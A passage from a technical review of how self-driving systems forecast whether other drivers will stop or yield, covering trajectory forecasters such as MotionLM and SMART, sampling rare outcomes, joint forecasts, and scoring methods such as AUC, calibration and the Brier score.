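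OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest accuracy and recall, the share of real yields that a model forecasts. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision, the share of forecast yields that happened. Precision matters more when a self-driving car is about to rely on the other driver yielding, because a wrong forecast of a yield could cause a collision. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

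A language model can use facts that nobody turned into a variable, such as faded crosswalk markings or a tree that hides the pedestrian. But in this study a person prepared the description of each encounter from video, and a moving car would have to produce its own within a fraction of a second. The models also gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. The explanation may help an engineer review a mistake, but a planner cannot weigh it against the harm of a crash the way it could weigh a probability.

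## Forecasting whole trajectories with learned models

The models described so far each predict one thing about one driver. A planner also needs forecasts of where that driver will stop, when a waiting driver will start moving again, and what the cyclist in the next lane will do. Many current systems therefore use a trajectory forecaster, a learned model that outputs several possible future paths for each road user, each with a probability. Software can calculate the probability that a driver will stop by adding the probabilities of the paths that include a stop before the intersection.

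### Inputs and the encoder

A trajectory forecaster usually receives the recent tracks of nearby road users, a map of the lanes and the state of the traffic lights. In the Waymo paper *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) trained a network to forecast the next eight seconds from one second of such history.

The first part of the network, the encoder, turns these inputs into lists of numbers that describe the scene. MotionLM's inputs use coordinates centred on the vehicle whose path the network is forecasting, so a left turn looks similar on any street. Attention layers then weight each item by its relevance to the others. If a driver is slowing 40 metres from the stop line, the network can relate the slowing to a red light or a stationary van ahead, which the speed-only Michigan models could not do.

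Such a network learns from recordings, rather than from a programmed rule, that drivers stop at red lights, and it may learn this imperfectly. *IntTrajSim* (2025) therefore checks generated paths at a signalised intersection for red-light running, unsafe braking, reversing and stops in the middle of the junction. A model that uses attention to respond to surrounding vehicles reduced mid-junction stops by 19.2 per cent and reversing by 5.6 per cent compared with the team's earlier model. The paper does not list red-light running among the improvements. A forecaster that generates too much red-light running will also underestimate the probability that a driver will stop.

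### A fixed set of weighted paths

One common design outputs a fixed number of paths, often six, with weights that add up to 1. For a car 40 metres from the line, the six might be:

| Forecast path | Weight |
|---|---|
| Stops at the line | 0.45 |
| Stops behind a queue, 12 m before the line | 0.15 |
| Turns left without waiting | 0.20 |
| Goes straight on | 0.12 |
| Turns right | 0.05 |
| Rolls 3 m over the line, then stops | 0.03 |

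The stop probability is the sum of the weights of the paths that stop before the line, here 0.60. The last path doesn't count because the driver has already entered the intersection.

This design is fast because the network produces all the paths at once. But an outcome that none of the six paths represents gets a probability of zero, even if it could happen. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *SMART* that computer memory limits the number of paths, and that nobody can be sure the chosen number covers the range of driver behavior.

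The weights can also change abruptly from one forecast to the next. If the weight on "turns left without waiting" jumps from 0.2 to 0.5 and back while the driver's speed barely changes, the planner may brake, release the brake and brake again. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) addresses this "flickering" by training the model to give weights that stay consistent over time.

### Motion as a sequence of tokens

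The other main design is based on language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Seff and colleagues divided each vehicle's path into half-second steps and represented each step with one of 169 motion tokens (13 possible values in each of two directions).

Each token records how a car's movement changes from one step to the next. A car travelling at a steady 10 metres per second covers 5 metres in every half-second step, so its tokens all mean "same as before". If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, each step is half a metre shorter than the last, so steady braking is the same token repeated. After ten repetitions the car has stopped.

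To generate a future, the network calculates a probability for each of the 169 tokens, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the vehicle's history, then repeats these steps for the next token. An eight-second future for two vehicles takes 16 draws per vehicle, or 32 total. Starting over can produce a different future, and there is no fixed limit on how many futures the software can sample.

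During training, the network predicts the next token from the driver's real movements. When it generates a future, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, so small errors can accumulate until the vehicle drifts somewhere no driver would go. Wu and colleagues reduced this risk in SMART by sometimes replacing the best-matching token in the training data with a slightly wrong one, so that the network learned to recover from such errors.

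For SMART, Wu and colleagues also took tokens from real driving. They cut recorded paths into half-second pieces and grouped similar ones, so each token is a short movement that some road user made. They cut the lane map into pieces of at most 5 metres and trained the network to predict the next piece of road as well as the next movement. When they trained SMART only on nuPlan, the four-city dataset, it scored 0.72 on Waymo's test of how realistically simulated road users behave. The two datasets cover different streets, so some of what the network learned about driving applied to streets outside its training data. Generating one step took less than 15 milliseconds.

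The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes a weakness in token models that it calls the "copying shortcut". Most half-second steps closely resemble the one before, so a network can do well in training by repeating the last token. This would be harmful in stop forecasting, where the useful evidence is the moment a driver begins to brake. BehaviorGPT, a later model, counters the problem by predicting several steps as a single unit.

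*Apollo World* (2026) gives its network each road user's goal as well as the map and recent movements, and updates all the road users step by step as the self-driving car acts. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that larger token models forecast better, as larger language models write better, but only with enough data. The Waymo training set supplies about 35 million tokens, which the researchers expanded eightfold by altering recorded scenes.

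### Reading a stop probability from sampled futures

Suppose that a token model generates 100 futures for an approaching car. Software checks each one for a half-second step before the line in which the car moves less than 0.5 metres, a speed below 1 metre per second. If 83 futures contain such a step, the stop probability is 83 per cent.

With *n* samples and a true probability *p*, the typical size of the chance error is

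√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 83 futures out of 100, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which is tolerable. Rare outcomes are harder to estimate. If a planner relies on the other driver stopping, it matters whether the chance that the driver keeps going is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and 100 samples cannot reliably distinguish the two. The table shows what happens at different true probabilities.

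| True chance of the outcome | Expected number in 100 futures | Chance that none of the 100 shows it | Futures needed for a typical error of a tenth of the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | Almost 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.003% | 900 |
| 1% | 1 | 37% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% | 99,900 |

When all 100 sampled futures show a stop, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per cent on the chance that the driver does not stop. Seff and colleagues sampled 512 futures from each of up to eight separately trained copies of their network, for a total of up to 4,096. In that many samples, a one-in-a-thousand outcome appears about four times, give or take two.

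The samples were then grouped into six weighted paths, because the Waymo benchmark requires six. An engineer who wants a stop probability is better off counting the stops in the ungrouped samples. The grouping is based on distance, so a car that stops at the line and one that creeps over it at walking pace may fall into the same group.

Planning software often lacks the computing time for thousands of samples. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a reduced version of SMART inside a planner that tests many candidate paths for the self-driving car and samples several futures for each. To limit computation, it draws only from the most likely tokens at each step. If a driver's sudden acceleration depends on a token outside that group, it will never appear, however many futures the software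 generates. The method also spreads each sampled position into a bell curve, which gives some probability to nearby positions but cannot restore a manoeuvre that no sample contains.

Importance sampling, a standard statistical remedy, draws rare outcomes more often and then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose the network gives a 1 per cent chance that a braking driver will release the brake in the next half-second. Software could draw the release half the time, giving each of those futures a weight of 0.02 and each of the others a weight of 1.98. About 50 of the 100 futures would then show what happens after a release, instead of about one. However, engineers must know in advance which tokens lead to the dangerous outcome.

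More samples reduce only the sampling error. They bring the count closer to the network's own probability, which may be wrong.

A car 100 metres away may need more than eight seconds to reach the intersection, so some eight-second futures end before the driver has stopped or entered. If the driver stops in 60 of 100 futures, enters in 25 and is still approaching at the end of the other 15, the probability of stopping is between 60 and 75 per cent, and a cautious planner would use 60.

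Forecasting whole paths also lets engineers answer different questions without retraining the network. In case A, the danger is that the left-turning driver will cross the self-driving car's lane before the car has passed. A driver who stops, waits two seconds and then turns in front of the car is still dangerous, even though a stop was correctly predicted. Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2022), in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, therefore counted the predicted futures in which the human driver entered the shared part of the road before the other vehicle got there.

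### Two cars at a four-way stop

A marginal forecast covers one road user without regard to what the others do. A joint forecast gives probabilities for combinations of actions by several road users. The difference is easiest to see at a four-way stop, where drivers must all stop and then take turns.

Two cars on crossing roads stop at almost the same moment. Each is perhaps 95 per cent likely to go within the next eight seconds. Both forecasts are right, but the chance that the cars will be in the middle of the junction together is close to zero, because one will wait for the other.

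Suppose that, over a shorter period of two seconds, each car has a 49 per cent chance of entering the intersection. Some forecasting systems have calculated joint probabilities by multiplying marginal ones, as if the drivers did not react to each other. The table compares the result with a plausible joint forecast.

| In the next two seconds | Joint forecast | Marginal forecasts multiplied |
|---|---|---|
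| Only the first car enters | 48% | 25% |
| Only the second car enters | 48% | 25% |
| Both enter | 1% | 24% |
| Neither enters | 3% | 26% |

Each car has a 49 per cent chance of entering the junction in both columns. Multiplying the two cars' probabilities gives a 24 per cent chance of a collision, which the drivers would almost certainly avoid. It also gives a 26 per cent chance that the junction will stay empty, which might lead a self-driving car waiting on a third road to pull out.

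Marginal forecasts can sometimes be shown to be inconsistent without further data. The chance that both cars enter is at least the sum of their separate chances minus 1. If a model gives each car a 70 per cent chance of entering in the same two seconds, the chance that both enter is at least 40 per cent. That is implausibly high if their paths cross, so at least one of the forecasts must be too high.

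Token models produce joint forecasts by generating the vehicles' movements together. MotionLM draws one token for each vehicle every half-second, and each draw depends on what all the vehicles have just done. If both cars at the four-way stop begin to roll, the model can make one brake half a second later. The draws within a step are independent, however, so both cars can start at once. Seff and colleagues justify this by noting that human drivers usually need at least half a second to react when a vehicle ahead brakes.

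Other models draw the vehicles' tokens one after another within the step, so that later vehicles respond to earlier ones. As the survey of mixed traffic notes, this treats the vehicles unequally for no good reason. The first vehicle's token doesn't depend on what the others do in that step. At a four-way stop, the order in which the model draws the tokens could influence which vehicle goes first.

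*SHARP* (2026) instead starts with marginal forecasts for each road user. Further attention layers then compare the road users' positions and candidate paths and turn them into a fixed number of joint futures for the whole scene.

Seff and colleagues measured the benefit of joint generation by comparing MotionLM with a version in which the vehicles did not respond to each other after the start. Forecast paths collided in 4.04 per cent of cases without the responses and 2.92 per cent with them. Joint generation removed only about a quarter of the collisions, so the forecasts a planner receives will still include some that real drivers would have avoided. The same method can hold the self-driving car to a chosen path and generate the others' responses, which is how *INTERACT* (2026) and Mustafa and colleagues use SMART in planning.

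### What companies have published

Companies have published a good deal about their research models, but that does not reveal which software drives their cars. MotionLM led Waymo's public benchmark for forecasting pairs of interacting road users, but its best results came from running eight copies of the network and sampling thousands of futures. Seff and colleagues left it to future work to train smaller networks fast enough for uses where delay matters.

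*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), also from Waymo, uses a similar token decoder to jointly forecast other road users' movements and plan the self-driving car's path. The researchers trained it on about 500,000 hours of driving and found that performance improved predictably as they increased the computing power used for training. The driving data are Waymo's own, so the finding rests on the company's account. The finding also concerns overall performance, which could improve while forecasts of rare failures to yield remained poor.

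*MiMo-Embodied* (2025), from the Chinese electronics and car maker Xiaomi, describes a model that takes images and text, answers questions about a traffic scene, forecasts what road users will do, and recommends a manoeuvre with a written justification. Xiaomi reports leading results on 12 driving benchmarks and has released the model, so outsiders can repeat those tests.

*DriveFoundry* (2026), published in November by the company's electric-car division, describes an end-to-end model that takes in camera images and produces the car's path. The model proposes several paths and predicts what the scene would look like one, two and three seconds into each. A separate program with fixed rules removes paths that break driving constraints, and the software ranks the rest using learned and rule-based scores.

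In a simulator, the largest version had fewer close encounters with other vehicles than NVIDIA's much larger Alpamayo 2 Super, but made less progress along the route. Xiaomi also reports that the model calculated fast enough in the company's own tests in real cars, but calculation speed doesn't measure how often the model misjudged another driver.

None of this model's five tasks outputs a probability that another driver will stop, though a stop can affect the predicted scenes and the scores for the car's paths. An engineer could train an extra output to estimate that probability from the network's internal numbers. Without that output, testers can see that the car waited, but not whether it waited because it expected the other driver to go.

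Written reasons may fill only part of this gap. A model might output "yield, because the oncoming car is not slowing", which a passenger or investigator can understand. But this gives no probability, and the network may have chosen its path for some other reason. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, the paper that introduced the KITScenes LongTail benchmark, is named for this second problem. Xiaomi's engineers object to written reasoning because generating the words takes time and a sentence leaves out much of what the network has calculated. Their model instead passes lists of numbers between its tasks, which is faster, but people cannot read them.

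### Comparisons with dedicated classifiers

A stop classifier such as the Michigan model predicts only whether a driver will stop, and researchers have tested several times whether a trajectory forecaster is better at this kind of prediction. None of these tests used a token model such as MotionLM or SMART. Most examined whether a driver takes a gap in traffic, which is close to the stop question in case A.

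Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov compared two trajectory forecasters with four yes-or-no models, including logistic regression, on lane changes on German highways, entries to German roundabouts, and left turns across oncoming traffic in a driving simulator. The yes-or-no models ranked drivers best in every lane-change test. At roundabouts and left turns, the two approaches did about equally well. Logistic regression was the best of the yes-or-no models whenever the test cases were a random sample. The larger forecaster, with ten times as many parameters, did worse than the smaller one. The datasets were small, with about 1,400 left turns, which favours simple models.

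They then chose the hardest cases, in which drivers took very small gaps or refused very large ones, and made each forecast at the last moment when it could still help. To be useful, a model had to identify every driver who went and still spare the self-driving car some unnecessary braking. None of the six models clearly beat random guessing at both the roundabouts and the left turns. A planner most needs to anticipate the drivers who take dangerously small gaps, so the good average scores offer only limited reassurance.

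*Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) later tested, on similar data, a simulation built from theories of how people perceive and decide. The simulation used only the positions and speeds of two vehicles. On the hardest cases, it was significantly better than logistic regression in six of eight comparisons and never significantly worse. Some knowledge of how drivers behave may therefore help more with unusual cases than a larger network does.

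In *STEP*, a newer comparison, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) tested four recent trajectory forecasters on whether drivers entering a German roundabout would yield. All four ranked drivers very well by how likely they were to yield, with AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99. But their probabilities were too inaccurate for a planner to use as they were, differing from observed frequencies by an average of 26 to 50 percentage points. One forecaster, Wayformer, had a gap of exactly 50 points after each of three kinds of training, which suggests that the conversion from paths to probabilities may have caused part of the error.

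The test also showed that the model with the most accurate paths need not give the best yield forecasts. Wayformer, which forecasts each vehicle separately, gave the most accurate paths when trained on the roundabout data. FJMP, a joint forecaster, gave the least accurate paths, but its yield forecasts had the smallest gap and tied for the best ranking. Schumann and colleagues credit its joint approach, which is plausible but not established, because the other two models also forecast jointly and their probabilities were little better than Wayformer's.

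*Graph Attention Networks for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision Dynamics at Unsignalized Intersections* (Jahan, 2026) measured how much information about other road users improves predictions. The study used 24,627 cases in which a driver had almost stopped within 5 metres of a stop line and then either crossed it or stayed. It compared a model that used attention to weigh nearby road users with a logistic regression on a few summary measurements. The attention model had an AUC of 0.844 against 0.805 at an all-way stop, and 0.867 against 0.726 at a T-junction. At the other two sites, logistic regression was ahead by less than 0.01. Information about other road users seems to help most where drivers must negotiate with each other.

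Trajectory forecasters have the advantage of breadth, since the same predictions cover where a car will stop, when it will leave and how others will respond. But they are harder to check than classifiers. An engineer can look for mistakes in a classifier by plotting its stop probability against speed and distance, but cannot plot a trajectory forecaster's output for every arrangement of vehicles, lanes and signals. Small input errors can also make their forecasts much worse. When Schumann and colleagues let an attacker alter recorded movements by at most 0.25 metres, the average error in Wayformer's predicted paths rose from 1.4 metres to about 10.

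The German yellow-light study suggests combining the two approaches. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a small classifier to forecast whether the driver would stop, then gave its prediction to a transformer that generated the car's acceleration step by step. Fixed limits kept the path physically possible, for instance by preventing a stopping car from accelerating. With the classifier's prediction, the forecast acceleration was off by about 0.5 metres per second squared on average. Without it, the error was 0.96 to 1.34, worse than the 0.87 from a formula that applied constant braking to drivers who stopped. The team had only 449 runs, and a transformer trained on far more might learn to predict the decision without the classifier.

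In this combination, the classifier's answer stays fixed once the light turns yellow, so a wrong answer makes the whole predicted path wrong. A system with a general forecaster could instead run a simple stop model alongside it and compare their predictions at every moment. Suppose the forecaster gives a 95 per cent stop probability for a car 20 metres from the line and travelling at 14 metres per second. Stopping would take a deceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared, more than any driver in the German test needed when choosing to stop, so the planner should not rely on that stop.

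## Scoring the forecasts

Most comparisons of stop models so far have used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a model ranks drivers by their likelihood of stopping. A planner acts on the predicted probability for each driver, so a model with a high AUC can still lead to bad decisions if its probabilities are inaccurate.

### Calculating AUC by hand

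Suppose nine drivers are all 40 metres from the same intersection. Four later stop and five do not. The table shows a model's forecast of the probability that each driver would stop. The last column gives the square root of each forecast, for the discussion of calibration below.

| Driver | Outcome | Forecast | Square root of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stopped | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | Stopped | 0.75 | 0.87 |
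| C | Stopped | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| D | Stopped | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| E | Did not stop | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| F | Did not stop | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| G | Did not stop | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| H | Did not stop | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| I | Did not stop | 0.10 | 0.32 |

AUC compares every stopper with every non-stopper, for a total of 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the stopper has the higher probability, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Drivers A and B outrank all five non-stoppers and score 5 each. C outranks every non-stopper except E and scores 4. D outranks H and I, ties with G and scores 2.5. The total is 16.5, so AUC is 16.5/20, or 0.825. Random guessing would average 0.5.

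Tan and colleagues calculated a separate AUC at every metre of the approach. The 2015 scores rose from 0.75 at 95 metres from the centre to over 0.80 by 60 metres and 0.90 by 25, and came close to 1 at the end. At 95 metres the model therefore put about one pair in four in the wrong order. At 10.5 metres per second, the average speed in these turns, a car takes 5.7 seconds to cover 60 metres and 2.4 seconds to cover 25. In case A, a self-driving car travelling at 15 metres per second needs five seconds to stop gently, so it would have to act on forecasts made when the AUC was still well below 0.90.

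The AUC values near 1 are weak evidence that the model can predict a stop, because drivers who have yet to stop so close to the centre of the intersection are probably already crawling. Even a driver who brakes at 3 metres per second squared can be travelling at no more than 5 metres per second when five metres from the centre. Most drivers who stop have done so before that point and count as non-stoppers once they move off, so the last few AUC values probably depend on a small number of stoppers.

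Scoring each metre separately avoids one kind of inflated result. About 45 per cent of the drivers have a stop ahead of them at 100 metres, and hardly any do at the centre. If researchers pooled all the distances, a model that used only each car's distance would score well above 0.5 by giving distant cars higher probabilities.

### Capture and false positive ratios

The planner needs a cut-off to turn a probability into a forecast of "stop" or "no stop", and the right cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Two ratios describe the errors at any cut-off. The capture ratio is the share of real stops that the model forecasts as stops. The false positive ratio is the share of non-stops that it forecasts as stops.

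With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the model in the example captures three of the four stops and wrongly forecasts a stop for one of the five other drivers (E), so its capture ratio is 75 per cent and its false positive ratio is 20 per cent. Raising the cut-off to 80 per cent removes the false positive, but the model then captures only one of the four stops (A).

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the capture ratio against the false positive ratio as the cut-off falls from 100 per cent to zero. In the example, each non-stopper adds a strip one-fifth wide to the area under the curve. The strip's height is the share of stoppers ranked above that driver, counting a tie as half. The heights for drivers E to I are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 1 and 1, so the area is their average, which is again 0.825.

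Tan and colleagues plotted both ratios at every metre for nine cut-offs, from 10 to 90 per cent. They treated each false positive as a crash, which is too pessimistic because the self-driving car may still have room to brake when the other driver fails to stop.

The terms change meaning between papers. Aoude and colleagues counted a predicted violation as a "positive", so their false positives are compliant drivers flagged as violators. At one setting, their support vector machine caught 84.7 per cent of violators and flagged 7.1 per cent of compliant drivers. In the Michigan terms, that is a capture ratio of 92.9 per cent and a false positive ratio of 15.3 per cent.

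### Equal AUCs, unequal errors

AUC averages over all cut-offs, including many that no planner would use. Suppose two models are each tested on ten stoppers and ten non-stoppers. Model X ranks everyone correctly except one non-stopper, whom it places above all ten stoppers. Model Y ranks everyone correctly except one stopper, whom it places below all ten non-stoppers. Each gets 10 of the 100 pairs wrong, so both have an AUC of 0.90. A planner using Y can choose a cut-off that identifies nine of the ten stoppers without including any non-stoppers, but with X, any cut-off that identifies a stopper also includes a driver who keeps going.

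Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Neurophysiological Sensors and Driver Models*, found a milder case. In a driving simulator, 17 people waited at stop signs and could merge into a gap in the arriving traffic or let it all pass. The researchers predicted merging from up to three facts: whether the person was under time pressure, whether the car behind the gap was automated, and the person's gender. With all three, AUC was 0.81 and the model missed 26 per cent of the merges. Without gender, AUC was 0.80 and the model missed 22 per cent. Damm and colleagues preferred the model with the lower AUC because a missed merge is the dangerous error: the driver pulls out after being predicted to wait. The difference between the models is small for a study of 17 people, and another cut-off might have changed which model missed fewer merges.

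### When violators are rare

AUC and the two ratios also leave out the base rate, which is how common the outcome is among the drivers a car meets. Violators made up 10.9 per cent of the MIT selection but are far rarer on the road. The table applies the MIT classifier's error rates to 100,000 drivers, once with 10.9 per cent violators and once with 0.1 per cent, which is still above the rate recorded at Peppers Ferry.

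| | 10.9% violate | 0.1% violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 10,900 | 100 |
| Violators flagged (84.7%) | 9,232 | 85 |
| Compliant drivers flagged (7.1%) | 6,326 | 7,093 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 59% | 1.2% |
| Violators among drivers not flagged | 1 in 51 | 1 in 6,000 |

The classifier ranks drivers equally well in both columns, but when violators are rare, almost all its alarms are false. A self-driving car that braked for every alarm would brake over 7,000 times to avoid 85 violators. The number of false alarms could be higher or lower, because the MIT test left out drivers who went through legally on green or yellow.

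The bottom row matters more to a car deciding which drivers it can rely on to stop. Overall, one driver in 1,000 would run the light, compared with one in 6,000 among drivers the classifier does not flag. When violations are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false and a larger share of the forecasts of a stop are correct.

In case B the stop is the rare event, so the planner depends on the less reliable forecast. Suppose that 10 in every 100 oncoming drivers stop, and that a model has a capture ratio of 80 per cent and a false positive ratio of 10 per cent. It will correctly forecast eight stops and wrongly forecast nine. More than half of the forecast stops are then false, and each could lead the self-driving car to turn in front of a moving vehicle. If 45 per cent of drivers stopped, as in the Michigan turns, about 87 per cent of the same model's forecast stops would be correct.

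Engineers can correct a model's probabilities for a new base rate by multiplying the forecast odds by the odds of the outcome on the road, divided by its odds in the training data. If a model trained on the MIT mix gives a 50 per cent chance of a violation, the forecast odds are 1. The odds of a violation are 0.122 in the training data and 0.001 on a road where 0.1 per cent of drivers commit one, so the corrected odds are about 0.008, or a 0.8 per cent chance. This works only if violators approach the light in the same way in both places.

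### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often drivers stop. Of the drivers it gives an 80 per cent chance of stopping, about 80 per cent should stop.

AUC cannot detect poor calibration, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Taking the square root of each forecast in the nine-driver table raises every probability but leaves the order unchanged, so AUC is still 0.825. The original forecasts add up to 4.35 expected stops, close to the four that happened, while the square roots add up to 6.0. A planner that relied on any stop forecast above 80 per cent would have relied only on driver A's under the original forecasts. It would also have relied on B's and E's under the square roots, and E did not stop.

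The gap between ranking and probability accuracy can be just as large with real data. The four trajectory forecasters at the German roundabout ranked drivers almost perfectly, but their probabilities were far off.

A calibration plot shows such errors. Engineers sort the forecasts into groups, such as those between 80 and 90 per cent, and plot each group's average forecast against the share of its drivers who stopped. For a well-calibrated model, the points lie near the diagonal. If the average forecast for 200 drivers was 85 per cent and only 150 of them (75 per cent) stopped, the model is probably overconfident, because the chance error on the observed share is about 3 points. With 20 drivers, the chance error would be about 10 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of overconfidence.

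Forecasts that a driver will almost certainly stop matter most and are the hardest to check. To tell whether drivers with a 99 per cent forecast stop 99 per cent of the time or only 97 per cent, an engineer might need 1,000 of them, of whom 10 would fail to stop in the first case and 30 in the second. The Michigan data contain 812 stops in total. Tan and colleagues' 2015 paper has no calibration plot, and its AUC profile alone does not show whether a planner could use the probabilities without adjusting them.

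The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures ranking and calibration together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a stop and 0 for no stop:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Driver A contributes (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 and driver E contributes 0.70² = 0.49. For all nine drivers, the score is 0.164 with the original forecasts and 0.221 with the inflated ones, so unlike AUC, it changes when the forecasts are inflated.

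Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. Suppose the true chance of a stop is 70 per cent. The expected score for a forecast *q* is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. Without the squaring, it would be 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*, which is lowest when *q* is 1, so a forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain that the driver will stop.

A Brier score needs a baseline for comparison. Forecasting the average stopping rate *s* for every driver gives a score of *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.247 in the example. The original forecasts reduce that error by about a third and the inflated ones by about a tenth. If 0.1 per cent of drivers fail to stop when required, a model that always forecasts a 0.1 per cent chance of failing to stop scores 0.001, which looks excellent even though the model is useless for telling drivers apart.

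The Brier score also adds little penalty for extreme overconfidence. If a driver keeps going after a 99 per cent stop forecast, the penalty is 0.980. After a 99.9 per cent forecast it is 0.998, though the planner would have treated the risk as ten times smaller. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the two forecasts more clearly, with penalties of 4.6 and 6.9.

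Poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor ranking. Engineers can use held-out data to fit an increasing curve that maps the model's forecasts to observed frequencies. The curve preserves the order of the forecasts, so it cannot improve AUC, and it stays valid only while drivers behave as they did in the held-out data.

### Testing on new drivers and new intersections

All these scores can be too good if the test drivers also appear in the training data. This probably affected the ten-part cross-validation that Tan and colleagues used to choose their six-metre window. The average driver made about 17 left turns, so if the split was random, about 14 of a driver's other 16 turns would have been in the training parts when one was in the test part. The model would already have been fitted to that driver's habits, and probably to some of the same junctions.

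Splitting by driver avoids this. Researchers could divide the 108 Michigan drivers into nine groups of 12, fit the model to the turns of 96 drivers, test it on the other 12, and repeat until they had tested on every group. They should make all choices, including the length of the window, using only the training groups. Otherwise, the best score among the 48 window lengths that the Michigan team compared may be partly due to luck.

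Aoude and colleagues split their 400 approaches at random. They could have split them by intersection instead, though not by driver, because the radar did not recognise returning cars. The CICAS-V project had recorded three intersections, so a team could train a model on two and test it on the third. That gives only three tests, and the scores might vary a good deal because violation rates at the three intersections differ more than fivefold. A company would want to know about that variation before sending cars to an intersection where it has no records.

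The right training-test split depends on where the car will drive. A taxi fleet that crosses the same intersections every day encounters new drivers at familiar intersections, so its engineers need to hold out drivers but not intersections. A company moving to a new city has to hold out both. For each test, it must remove from the training data every turn by a test driver and every turn at a test intersection, which quickly leaves little to train on if the dataset is small.

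### How certain the AUC is

Repeated turns by the same people also make a score look more precise than it is. For their 2017 AUCs at 94 metres, Tan and colleagues gave 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.72 to 0.76 for ordinary BART and 0.76 to 0.80 for the model with a personal term for each driver. They used a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. For an AUC of *A* from *n*₁ stoppers and *n*₀ non-stoppers, a common form of it is

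variance = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₀ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

Here *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the chance that two random stoppers both outrank one random non-stopper, and *Q*₀ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) approximates the chance that one random stopper outranks two random non-stoppers. With 812 stoppers, 1,011 non-stoppers and an *A* of 0.74, the standard error is 0.012, which gives the published interval.

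The formula assumes that every turn is independent. When each driver contributes *m* turns and the correlation between turns by the same driver is ρ, statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 17 turns per driver and a correlation of 0.14, the middle of the range that Tan and colleagues found, the design effect is 1 + 16 × 0.14, or about 3.2. The 1,823 turns therefore carry about as much information as 560 independent ones. The intervals should be about 1.8 times as wide (the square root of 3.2), or 0.70 to 0.78 for ordinary BART and 0.74 to 0.82 for the model with personal terms.

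This is a rough illustration, since the design effect formula applies to averages, not AUC. The 0.14 is the correlation for the hidden propensity to stop, and the correlation between yes-or-no outcomes is lower, about 0.09. That reduces the design effect, but drivers made unequal numbers of turns, which increases it. The two corrections nearly cancel, so the interval is still about 1.7 times too narrow.

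Overlapping intervals do not prove that the two models are equally good, because both made forecasts for the same turns. A better method is to draw 108 drivers at random from the 108, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between the models' AUCs using all of those drivers' turns. After about a thousand repetitions, the spread of the differences shows how certain the improvement is.

### Scores for whole paths

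Trajectory forecasters need other scores because they output a set of paths. Most benchmarks measure displacement error, the distance in metres between the forecast and real positions. By the standard definitions, average displacement error is the mean distance over all time steps, and final displacement error is the distance at the last one (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*). When a model outputs several paths, usually six, the benchmarks score only the path closest to what happened, and the results are called minADE and minFDE.

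These scores can favour a forecast that gets the driver's manoeuvre wrong over one that gets it right. If a driver stops exactly at the line, a forecast that the car stops 4 metres short has a final error of 4 metres. A forecast that it rolls 2 metres into the intersection has a final error of 2 metres and scores better, although the driver stopped at the line.

Scoring only the closest path also ignores the probabilities. If a model gives a 2 per cent weight to the path in which the driver stops, and the driver stops, minADE can still be zero. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* therefore also reports a weighted error, which multiplies each path's error by its probability. This penalises the model in the example, but it has the same flaw as using the plain difference in the Brier calculation. If a driver stops 70 per cent of the time, a forecaster gets the best expected score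 by giving all the weight to stopping.

The miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the forecast paths ends close enough to the real position. Waymo's benchmark sets separate tolerances along and across the direction of travel and widens them at higher speeds and for forecasts further ahead.

Mean average precision does use the probabilities. The benchmark sorts the real paths into eight groups by shape: two for U-turns, two for ordinary turns, two for paths that veer slightly to one side, one for driving straight on and one for stationary vehicles. Within each group, a forecast path close enough to the real one counts as correct. Average precision is high when the model gives correct paths higher probabilities than incorrect ones, and the final score is the mean over the groups. No group is specifically for drivers who brake to a stop. "Stationary" covers vehicles that hardly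 move, so a driver who slows from 10 metres per second and waits at the line would fall under "straight", along with those who drove through.

### Whether better scores give better driving

Researchers can test whether a score is worth improving by connecting several forecasters to the same planner in a simulator and checking whether those with better scores produce better driving. Tran and colleagues did this with eight forecasters and two planners, running 50 simulated scenarios for each combination. They rated the driving by how often the car came within a metre of another road user, its average speed and its smoothness. Average displacement error on recorded data had no significant correlation with driving performance. With the more sophisticated planner, forecasters with larger errors tended to produce better driving, but this trend was not significant either.

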